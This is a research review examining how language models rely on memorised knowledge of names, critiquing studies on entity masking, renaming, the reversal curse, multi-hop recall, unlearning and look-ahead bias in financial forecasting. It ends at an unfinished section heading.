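Another experiment in the paper kept the original names and changed only the instructions. GPT-4o scored about the same when told to recall the lines without reasoning as it did with no such instruction. Its score fell from 78% to about 70% when it was told to reason from relationships and personality without recalling who said what. Jiang and Ferraro infer that GPT-4o usually relies on recall. But the score would also have stayed about the same if the model did not follow the instruction to recall, and it would also have fallen if the longer list of demands in the other prompt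 interfered with the task.

Researchers could separate verbatim memory from knowledge of the characters by paraphrasing every line and keeping the names. A model that had relied on memorised dialogue should then do much worse, while one that had relied on knowledge of the characters should do nearly as well. Researchers could also write new scenes for the same characters, since no model could have memorised those scenes.

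### The human check

Jiang and Ferraro tested whether renaming removed information that a reader needs. Three graduate students answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the original names, then again with the new ones. Jiang and Ferraro report that scores changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and conclude that any fall in a model's score must come from its reliance on verbatim memory.

| Participant | Original names | New names |
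|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the series | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Had not seen the series | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Knew the series | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The largest change in these figures is 2.7 points, but the appendix text gives 7.2. The percentages are also puzzling, because 46.2% of 100 questions is not a whole number.

Even with the figures corrected, this check could not support the conclusion. Two of the participants did not know the characters, so renaming them could not hide anything the participants knew. The third knew the characters, but had just answered the same questions with the familiar names and could remember the answers. A better design would give each person the original version of half the questions and the renamed version of the rest.

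The person who knew the series scored at least 25 points higher than the others on the original questions. Few viewers memorise scripts, so the difference probably came from general knowledge of the characters. One person is weak evidence, but the result suggests that this knowledge raises scores considerably, and that a model that can't connect it to the new names would score much lower.

### What paraphrasing protects against

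Because IRC-Bench changes the wording as well as the names, a model can't answer by completing a sentence it has memorised.

Srivastava and colleagues translated their passages into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which they could find no published versions of the novels. GPT-4o's score on name cloze, which asks for the hidden name, fell from 38.6% in English to 6.3% in the new translations. This suggests that the original wording had helped it supply most of the names, but it could still identify the book 69.4% of the time without that wording.

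That recognition depended heavily on the characters' names, which the translations kept. When the researchers also hid the names, the models identified the book in only 6.7% of the new translations on average, though that average includes several small models. IRC-Bench also changes the wording and removes names, which should make its sources harder to recognise, but stronger models may still recognise a source from its content. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author, because clues in the content remain.

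IRC-Bench can't remove those clues because the task depends on them. A passage about someone who ran the relief committee after the Berkeley fire must keep enough detail to identify the fire, and the same detail may identify the interview. A model that recognises the interview could then recall the name from it, even if GPT-4.1-mini had thoroughly reworded the passage.

Most of the interviews are probably too obscure for the models to recognise often. They are public, but few can have appeared online as often as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Aperstein and colleagues do not report testing whether the models recognise the interviews.

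Such a test would be easy to run on the original transcripts. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) extends the name cloze to other improbable words, such as "hexagon" in the insult "you're basically a hexagon". Researchers could hide such words in the interviews and ask each model to supply them. They could then compare each model's IRC-Bench scores on interviews it has memorised with its scores on the rest, using targets of similar fame because well-known interviews are more likely to be about well-known people and events.

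## Recalling facts from a description instead of a name

A model may correctly give the date of Claudette Colvin's arrest but fail to name the woman police arrested on a Montgomery bus in March 1955. Both questions depend on the same fact, but the second requires the model to recall the name from a description. A wrong answer in a recovery task can therefore mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it learned it but can't recall it this way.

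### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, which they called the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

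*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the "A is B" shorthand can mislead, because swapping the two sides does not always give a valid question. For example, Rosa Parks was arrested in Montgomery, but so were other people. A fair reversed question needs a description that fits only one answer, and so does a recovery task.

The usual explanation is that most language models learn by predicting the next word, so they learn facts in the order the text states them. *DiffER* (2026) describes the resulting memory as one-way, because the first item brings up the second but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments. Models that saw facts in both orders during training did almost equally well on forward and reversed questions, so the problem was not that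 they misunderstood the reversed relation.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure, but changes to the training data can reduce it a lot. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues got a small model to answer 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none when it trained only on forward statements.

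The effect is modest in recent large models. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and checked whether each of 13 models had stored them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that fact. They then asked about the stored facts without the article. GPT-5, without written reasoning, recalled 82.9% of them in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With written reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

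The reversed questions were no harder than the others when Calderon and colleagues made them multiple-choice. The models could recognise the right name in a list even when they could not produce it.

This complicates the separate knowledge test that Bean and colleagues suggest, because asking a model when police arrested Colvin tests only whether it can recall the fact from her name. Researchers should also describe the arrest and ask who was arrested, once as an open question and once with her name among several options.

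### Recalling two facts in a row

ShadowBench requires a second step, from the person to another fact. Researchers who study two-step recall call the middle item, here the person, the bridge.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested whether models can answer two-step questions without writing down the intermediate answer. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer is 1984 and the final answer is the United States. But a model could also answer "United States" because that phrase often appears near Johansson's name in its training data.

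To rule out this shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared together in any of them. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the first item removed, and scored each model only on questions where it could state both facts separately.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without writing out the steps, and 92.8% when it wrote them out. The low figure comes mostly from questions where the bridge is a year, which make up about 96% of the test set. GPT-4o got only 5.7% of those right, compared with 84.5% when the bridge was a country. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

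Later work gives two reasons why a model that knows both facts may still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in studies of models' internal workings, a model often retrieves the bridge but does not use it in its later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models often skip the bridge and rely on a direct association between the first item and the last.

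ShadowBench does not exclude that association. Both facts in a question come from the same Wikipedia article, so every question would fail the filter that Yang and colleagues used. A model trained on many texts that mention both Hyperloop and Neuralink could match them without identifying Elon Musk.

### ShadowBench with the name put back

Maharjan and Liu measured how much removing a name hurts performance by asking four-option questions both with the person's name and with "the subject" in its place. They compared famous people with little-known ones, using a popularity score based on page views, references and article length. The famous group came from the top 10% in each profession, and the little-known group from the bottom 10% of those with articles of at least 15 sentences.

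The table shows accuracy with the name, then without it.

| People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 74.5% → 62.0% | 97.6% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 96.1% |
| Technology, little-known | 56.7% → 56.7% | 89.1% → 76.6% | 91.6% → 80.7% |
| Tennis, famous | 58.0% → 47.8% | 93.4% → 87.3% | 93.4% → 88.1% |
| Tennis, little-known | 56.6% → 53.6% | 85.1% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 79.1% |
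| Acting, famous | 54.1% → 44.0% | 96.8% → 95.4% | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| Acting, little-known | 40.3% → 41.0% | 77.6% → 56.9% | 78.4% → 61.7% |

The largest drops are for little-known actors, where GPT-5.4 lost 20.63 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16.73. Averaging the three professions for all five models that Maharjan and Liu tested gives a clearer pattern:

| Model | Points lost, famous people | Points lost, little-known people |
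|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 11.1 |

Without the name, the two small models were only slightly less accurate on little-known people, because they had memorised few facts about them. Even with the name, Llama answered only 33.6% of the questions about little-known actors correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The larger models have memorised many more of these facts, so their accuracy drops more when the name is missing. For famous people, the drop shrinks steadily as the models improve.

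### How often did Claude identify the person?

The scores allow a rough estimate. Let *i* be the share of questions about little-known actors for which Claude works out who the person is. Suppose that it then does as well as it does with the name (78.42%), and that otherwise it guesses among the four options (25%). Its score without the name was 61.69%, so:

78.42*i* + 25(1 − *i*) = 61.69

*i* = (61.69 − 25) / (78.42 − 25) = 0.687

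On these assumptions, Claude identified the person about 69% of the time. The same calculation gives 61% for GPT-5.4 on the same people, and 99% for Claude on famous actors.

The first assumption probably makes the estimate too high. Claude has likely memorised more about the people it can identify, so it should score above 78.42% on them. If it scored 90%, identifying 56% of the people in the benchmark would be enough to explain the result.

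The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model that can't name an actor may still rule out an option that doesn't suit the career described, or match two facts that often appear together. If it got 40% right, the estimate would again be 56%. But a model that names the wrong actor may choose an option that is true of that actor, and so do worse than guessing. If models got 15% right when they failed to identify the actor, the estimate would rise to 74%.

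Asking Claude to name the person in each description would replace this estimate with a count.

### Why fame matters

Fame affects scores more when the name is missing. Claude scored 20.7 points higher on famous actors than on little-known ones when the name was given, and 36.9 points higher when it wasn't.

When Maharjan and Liu used equal numbers of people and questions in each group, Claude still scored 96.5% on famous actors and 65.7% on little-known ones. So the gap isn't explained by the little-known group having more people, and therefore more possible wrong options.

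Calderon and colleagues found that fame affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without written reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Reasoning narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

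The reversal curse may be part of the reason. Many texts describe a famous person's life, and they present the facts in different orders. For example, some sentences about Rosa Parks mention the bus before her name. A little-known actor may have only one article, in which nearly every sentence starts with the actor, so a model would get much less practice at recalling the name from the facts. Nobody has tested this explanation on ShadowBench. Researchers could do so by training a small model on invented people and separately varying how often each fact appears and in which order.

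### Is the problem inherent to transformers?

Maharjan and Liu conclude that dependence on names is "an inherent property of Transformer-based retrieval". The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Their results show that removing a name often lowers scores, but don't support the claim that this dependence is inherent to transformers.

Claude lost only 0.6 points on famous actors. If the transformer design itself made names necessary, the loss should be larger even for famous people. Maharjan and Liu also tested only transformers, so they can't tell whether the cause is the design, the training data or the task.

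The task itself would lower accuracy somewhat, because misidentifying the person can lead to a wrong answer. A human expert would also have to identify the person first.

The descriptions of little-known people may also be less distinctive. Maharjan and Liu checked by hand that each description pointed to one person, but judging by the number of questions, they had only about four usable facts for each little-known actor, compared with about eight for each famous one. If some descriptions of little-known people fit several actors, even a model with perfect recall would lose points.

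In another benchmark, models recalled facts almost as well from descriptions as from names when the descriptions gave ample clues. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked about facts on which sources disagree and scored models on whether they recalled both versions. They wrote each question once with a name and once with at least two clues instead. For example, one question asked for Mother Teresa's birth date, and its paired version asked for the birth date of the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize.

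Across eight frontier models, complete recall differed by an average of 0.65 percentage points between names and clues (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31). Four models did better with names and four with clues. The facts were obscure, but the people in the printed examples are often famous, and "founded the Missionaries of Charity" identifies Mother Teresa almost as directly as her name. Pan and colleagues therefore give good evidence that models don't always need a name, but their results are not good evidence that a vague description of a little-known person is enough.

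The cost of the extra step can be separated from a problem with using the result. For each ShadowBench item, researchers could ask a model three questions:

- Who does this description fit?
- Which of the four facts is true of this named person?
- Which of the four facts is true of the person described?

If a model answers the first two questions correctly but fails the third, it can do each step but can't combine them. If it usually fails the third question only when it has failed one of the others, the drop in accuracy comes from the extra step. Wrong answers to the first question would also reveal descriptions that fit someone else.

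### When written reasoning helps

In ShadowBench, written reasoning often lets a model work out the missing name. One question describes the founder of the space company Blue Origin. Qwen3-8B wrote that this was Jeff Bezos, recalled that he also founded Amazon, and chose the option about Amazon.

Reasoning raised Qwen's score by 4 to 8 points in all six groups. With reasoning, Llama's average rose from 36.6% to 48.8% on famous people but fell from 41.7% to 36.1% on little-known ones. This may be because reasoning helps a model that can find the right name but misleads one that settles on a wrong name, although Maharjan and Liu did not test that.

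They tested whether Qwen used the names it wrote by repeating 50 questions it had answered correctly, this time telling it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They call this direct causal evidence that the model relies on the name.

The experiment supports their view but probably exaggerates the effect. Because they chose only questions that Qwen had got right, the starting score had to be 100%, and some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without the ban. An instruction to avoid certain words may also disrupt reasoning in other ways. They could have measured both effects by asking the questions again unchanged, and then with a ban on some unimportant word. Qwen also remained far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it often did not need to write the name. (63% of 50 is 31.5, so the figure may be an average of several runs.)

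In IRC-Bench, reasoning did not help in the same way. Aperstein and colleagues first compared direct answers at a temperature of 0 with reasoned answers at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, so the two sets of answers differed in randomness as well as reasoning. They then repeated the reasoning tests at 0 for the two OpenAI models but not for Llama. The table uses the repeated tests where they exist, and shows the direct-answer score followed by the score with reasoning.

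| Model | Exact name | Loosest rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% → 25.6% | 35.1% → 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.7% → 19.4% | 35.9% → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning at 0.7 | 13.9% → 6.2% | 20.2% → 12.2% |

Reasoning clearly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores. It probably lowered Llama's too, though some of that drop may come from the higher temperature. With reasoning, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on exact names but almost 4 points higher under the loosest scoring rule. Aperstein and colleagues describe GPT-4o's performance as level, based on its alias scores (33.3% without reasoning and 33.5% with it).

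They suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model fixate on one cue at a time, so it gives a name that fits that cue but not the whole passage. They did not test this. If they are right, wrong answers given after reasoning should fit one cue and contradict others more often than wrong answers given directly.

Another possible reason is that the prompt told models to decide on the type of target before naming it, so a model that wrongly decided on a person could no longer answer with a city. Aperstein and colleagues also limited reasoned answers to 300 tokens, which may have cut some off before the name. They sorted errors by type for direct answers but not for reasoned ones. Anyone with the saved answers could count how often each problem occurred.

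Reasoning is also less likely to lead to a wrong answer in ShadowBench, because a model that names the wrong person may notice that none of the four options fits and try another name. IRC-Bench has no options, so nothing in the question reveals the mistake. The models also differ. Qwen3-8B was trained to reason before answering, while the IRC-Bench models were only instructed to do so.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

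Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when there is no problem to break into steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two sets of mostly simple factual questions.

The first is that writing more words gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself mattered. But no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning when the model had many attempts at each question.

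The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could when given a list of the first nine.

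False facts had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

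This could explain why reasoning hurt the smaller models on IRC-Bench, since a model with less knowledge is likely to write more false facts. It would also fit Llama's losses on little-known people in ShadowBench. The evidence is indirect, because Gekhman and colleagues used ordinary questions rather than either benchmark. A direct test would check the facts in the models' IRC-Bench reasoning and compare attempts at the same passage with and without factual errors.

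### Forgetting the name but not the person

Researchers use machine unlearning to try to make a trained model forget something, such as personal data, and usually check the result with questions that include the name. Maharjan and Liu found that such questions can overstate how much a model has forgotten. They used three unlearning methods to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk, then gave it ShadowBench questions that it had previously answered correctly by identifying him. With one method, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on questions that named Musk fell from 0.31 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. It still answered 65% of the ShadowBench questions correctly and wrote his name in its reasoning 92% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about similar people also fell, from 100% to 76%, so some of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model. When Maharjan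 and Liu repeated the test with little-known people, the model never wrote the person's name but still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. They suggest that it had linked the two facts directly, the shortcut that Yang and colleagues designed their test to exclude.

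## What a change in score after replacing names shows

Hiding names can change a model's score for three reasons. The model may lose access to what it remembers about the people or companies. The text may lose information that any reader would need. The replacements may also confuse the model even though the text still contains everything needed for the answer. Only the first reason involves memory, but researchers often run a task with and without names and treat the drop in score as the part that came from memory, as Jiang and Ferraro did when they renamed characters in television scripts.

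If *M*, *I* and *C* are the points lost to blocked memory, missing information and confusion, then:

score with names − score without names = *M* + *I* + *C*

A ten-point drop could be due entirely to memory or not at all, because a single difference between scores is not enough to separate three unknowns. A drop of zero is also ambiguous. *M* is negative when the model remembers something misleading, so the benefit of blocking that memory can cancel out a loss of information. *M* also counts only the memory that the masking blocked. If a model still recognises a company without its name, memory can raise both scores equally, which leaves the difference unchanged.

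### What placeholders do to a question

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks. The models answered each question as written, then again with names and other identifying details replaced by numbered labels, such as LOC-1 for the first location. Average scores fell by 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points.

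One question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the right option is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. When LOC-1 and LOC-2 replaced the Earth and the Sun, the model switched to an option in which LOC-1 casts its shadow on LOC-2. The right answer could still be identified, because the Moon kept its name and only the right option puts it between the other two bodies. Deußer and colleagues say that removing key names can make the right answer impossible to identify, but here the labels seem to have caused the error without removing any information the model needed.

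Another question asks what happened to the euro when its price went from $1.36 to $1.40. Replacing both prices with labels removed the information anyone would need to tell whether the euro had risen or fallen, and the model guessed wrong.

A third example seems to be a marking error. In a medical question, the labels hid three of the four answer options. The model changed its answer from D to A and received credit for A. Deußer and colleagues describe this as a coincidental improvement, but the answer key they print gives C, so both answers were wrong.

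Deußer and colleagues also compared different replacements using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On MUSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, it scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with general labels such as "CITY", and 0.52 with the names blanked out. All three versions hide the same names, so they should block roughly the same memories, and the 18-point gap between numbered labels and blanks must mostly have other causes. Blanks remove information, making it hard to tell characters apart. They also make marking harder, because the researchers put the original names back into each answer before scoring it, and a blank doesn't show which name to restore.

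Small differences in these results may mean little, because GPT-4o mini's score on MUSR with the names left in is 0.70 in the main results but 0.73 in the comparison of replacements. Warning the model that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

The largest drop was on RGB, which asks models to answer from several retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. RGB accounts for more than half of the average loss for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, the two models with the largest losses. Without it, Qwen's average drop would be 3.2 points instead of 6.9. Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on names, but the evidence comes largely from RGB. The weakest model's scores also had less room to fall, since it scored about zero on two of the benchmarks even with names.

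On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models did better without names. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations from training. If so, *M* was negative, and anyone who treated the change in score as a measure of memorisation would wrongly conclude that the models had not used memory.

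### Earlier name-replacement tests

Researchers were replacing names to test for memorisation well before the current models. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) changed the name that answered each question wherever it appeared in the passage, then checked whether models could still find the answer. The table shows results for BERT, an early language model.

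| Name in the passage | SearchQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5% | 81.2% |
| Taken from another answer in the test | 53.6% | 78.7% |
| Taken from a database of real names | 50.2% | 78.8% |
| Random letters | 23.6% | 76.9% |

On SearchQA, replacing names with random letters lowered scores by 30 points more than replacing them with other names from the same test. Memorised knowledge about the original names can't explain this difference, because both replacements remove those names. BERT was also much worse at handling unfamiliar strings.

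The drops on SQuAD are small, probably because people had marked the answers in passages that contained the evidence. The passages in SearchQA are web snippets that include the answer but may not support it. In some of them, the name may have been the best evidence.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, tested programs that read a sentence and decide how two named things in it are related, for example whether one is a member of the other. Replacing the names lowered one program's score from 72.7 to 45.0. However, the researchers kept replacing the names in each sentence until the program made a mistake, up to 200 times. If each replacement had a 1% chance of causing a mistake, 87% of sentences would fail at least once in 200 attempts. The result shows that some names can mislead the program, but not how much it relies on names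 in ordinary use.

The same study shows how much a name can reveal without any memory of its owner. A version of the program scored 21.3 when the researchers hid the names completely, and 44.9 when they also gave the type of each hidden name, such as person or organisation.

### Trading on headlines without company names

To measure look-ahead bias, Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, with and without the company's name. For the masked version, a program replaced the company's name, its abbreviation and the names of up to 20 of its products with "Blahblahblah". For each version, they calculated the returns from buying shares after good news and selling them short (betting that the price would fall) after bad news.

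GPT-3.5's average daily returns on headlines from its training period rose when names were masked, from 25.1 to 31.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on one set of headlines and from 10.7 to 13.8 on another. Only the second rise was statistically significant. If memory had been increasing the returns, masking should have lowered them.

Glasserman and Lin argue that remembering the outcome can only help, so knowledge of the companies must have hurt more than that memory helped. They call this the distraction effect, meaning that a model's general opinion of a company interferes with its reading of the news. On headlines from after the training period, the difference was not significant on either set. They take this as a sign that most of the distraction came from knowledge of later events. But the later period had only 314 trading days, against about 1,700 in the earlier one,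 so the test could easily have missed an effect.

Glasserman and Lin give the example of a headline about Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan when the headline included Allergan's name, but good when the name was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later, and they suggest that the model remembered the collapse. However, the masked headline still included Pfizer's name and the price, which are enough to identify Allergan. The name clearly affected the answer, but the model may have been able to recognise the company in both versions.

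Entity neutering is meant to remove clues like these. One model repeatedly masks and paraphrases the text until another can no longer identify the company. Engelberg, Mullins and co-authors, who developed the method, treat the difference between results on the original and neutered texts as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. The bound holds if neutering blocks all the relevant memory and does not improve the results in other ways. Even then, the true bias could be far below the bound, because the difference also includes any effects of lost information and confusion.

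### Testing after the knowledge cutoff

A model can't remember outcomes from after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used events after the cutoff to measure how much masking harms predictions when there is no memory of the outcome to remove. They took 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls (where executives discuss results with investors) from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff was October 2023, estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit rating within a year.

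The researchers ran this on the original transcripts, on versions with placeholders, and on neutered versions. They relate the scores with a simple equation, where *R* is the score from the original text and *A* is the score from a masked text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

*A* = *ρR* + *u*

The correlation *ρ* between the original and masked scores measures how much of the original assessment remains after masking, and *u* is the part of the masked score that is unrelated to the original. *ρ* was about 0.90, so *u* made up 1 − 0.90<sup>2</sup>, or about 19%, of the variance in the masked scores. If *u* is just noise, the masked score should predict downgrades only *ρ* times as strongly as the original.

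The table shows how much the chance of a downgrade rose when the score rose by one standard deviation, and how often GPT-4o-mini could name the company.

| Text | Rise in chance of downgrade | Company identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points | Name given |
| Placeholders | 4.7 points | 66.9% |
| Neutered | 4.9 points | 9.0% |

The equation predicts a loss of 5.5 points for the masked texts. The observed loss was somewhat larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. When Wu and colleagues combined the original score with either masked score, the masked score added nothing detectable. This is consistent with *u* being mostly noise.

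Memory of the outcomes could not have helped, so the loss must have come from missing information or confusion. The loss was about the same for both methods, even though neutering hid the companies much better. So the loss doesn't seem to depend mainly on whether the model can name the company.

Part of the explanation is that the masking hid figures and dates as well as names, and replaced words such as "today" and "annual". When the researchers kept the numbers but masked the rest, the rise in the chance of a downgrade recovered from 4.7 to 5.8 points. It was also 5.8 points when they kept only the names of people and organisations, and 4.9 when they kept only places.

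To see how masking changed the model's judgments, Wu and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini rate each transcript on ten factors that S&P considers, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote a passage to support each rating. After masking, the model often chose different passages. With placeholders, it kept the same passage for only 34% of its original reasons about competitive position. In other cases it quoted the same passage but rated the risk differently.

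To compare the two effects, they measured how much predictive power was lost when each change was introduced alone and when it was introduced after the other, then averaged the two results. Choosing different evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss, and reading the same evidence differently accounted for about 59%. Some quotations might change even if the model read the same transcript twice, so a repeat run on the original texts would be a useful baseline.

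We can't tell from these shares how much of the loss came from missing information and how much came from confusion. A model might rate the same passage differently because a figure is missing or because it misreads a placeholder. Masked texts also tended to get higher risk ratings, but a uniform rise would not hurt prediction, because the riskiest companies would still have the highest scores.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation by adding transcripts from the year before the cutoff. If GPT-4o-mini had memorised downgrades, its scores for the original transcripts should have predicted them better in that year. The scores were instead 0.5 points worse at predicting downgrades, but the published figures imply a 95% margin of error of about three points either way, so a modest benefit from memorisation is still possible. Because many of the one-year outcomes fell after the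 cutoff, the researchers repeated the test for downgrades within three months and again found no sign that memorisation helped.

### Companies that models can still recognise

Masking can also remove too little. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company and the quarter. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls by each of the "Magnificent Seven" big technology companies. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

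Smaller companies can be recognisable too. The neutered statement of Ethan Allen, a furniture company, had no names, figures, places or dates. It still mentioned design centres, a retail division and a change in the tax laws, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

These rates are much higher than the 9.0% that Wu and colleagues found for neutered transcripts. They sampled a much wider range of companies and used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify them. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), recent commercial models identified the company behind masked news 62% to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%.

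Hiding a company is easier when the input has few distinctive details. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a trading benchmark that replaces stock codes and dates with aliases and shuffles the aliases between runs. In a test, ten attackers recovered both the stock and the date at most 1.5% of the time, but the stock alone may have been easier to identify.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) swaps details between similar passages from different companies instead of using placeholders. In its example of an earnings call by the chipmaker AMD, many models could still recognise the company from the combination of "Financial Analyst Day", May 6 and New York, even with its name and executives hidden. Swapping the date and place with those from another company breaks this combination and keeps the text natural. But the text then contains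 false statements, which could mislead a model when the answer depends on the date or place.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model's failure to name the company does not prove that the masking worked, because memorised knowledge may still affect the answer. For example, a model given an optimistic 2007 article about housing may fail to identify the companies but still use memorised information about the financial crisis that followed.

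Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked, for each quarter, whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010 that its training data covered, but for only 40% of the quarters after its real cutoff.

Researchers can also measure memory directly, with the names left in, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does. Slides titled *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* give the example of asking a model whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on July 29, 2020, with no news or other context. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Such confidence suggests that it had memorised the rise, because the prompt contained nothing to reason from. Comparing many of these answers with actual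 prices shows whether the confidence reflects memory or guesswork.

### Famous and unknown names in the same text

Wang and Song isolated memory more cleanly by giving models texts that differed only in whether the person had a famous name or a matched control name. Neither version contained a placeholder or left out a detail. They used up to four controls for each of the 995 public figures. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name that matched the figure's region and gender.

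Their finding that no model answered from memory when the text contradicted it agrees with some earlier work. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) took questions that a question-answering system had answered correctly and replaced the correct answer in the passages it had retrieved. A system trained and tested with a single passage still gave the original answer 10.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for one that used 100 passages.

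A test that used only contradictory texts would therefore have found no memory problem in any of the models Wang and Song tested. The problem appeared only in GPT-5.6 Luna, and only when the text did not mention the facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no remembered occupations, ages or countries. When one text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and had a small vegetable garden, Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment and explained that she was an entertainer.

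In the controls, names that shared only the first name or surname never produced these labels, and names that differed by one edit produced them about 1% of the time. So Luna was responding to the whole name, not just to the first name or surname. Wang and Song also report no effect for the famous people that Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14 of them. Even if Luna had treated them like the others, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no remembered occupations in a group that small.

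Human checkers who recognise the name may accept these labels, which would also pass a comparison with an encyclopedia. To catch the problem, a test has to include texts that don't contain the answer.

Luna's gap between famous and invented names for remembered occupations widened from 17.0 to 25.7 points when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed, and to 29.3 points when it offered a bonus for specific answers.

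Masking the names eliminated these labels with little loss of accuracy in this study. On texts that used pronouns to indicate gender, all three models labelled gender correctly every time with names masked. Adding a sentence instead to warn that the person might share a name with someone famous also eliminated the labels, but it lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%.

Masking has other drawbacks that don't show up in such short texts. It depends on software finding every name, and it removes signs of a person's background that some studies need. It is also unsuitable when the task is to identify the person. Wang and Song suggest running the task with and without names and examining the cases where the answers differ. They knew which answer was right from the way their texts were designed, but with ordinary documents a researcher would have to check whether the name had prompted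 the model to recall something memorised or had provided useful information.

### Separating memory from the other costs

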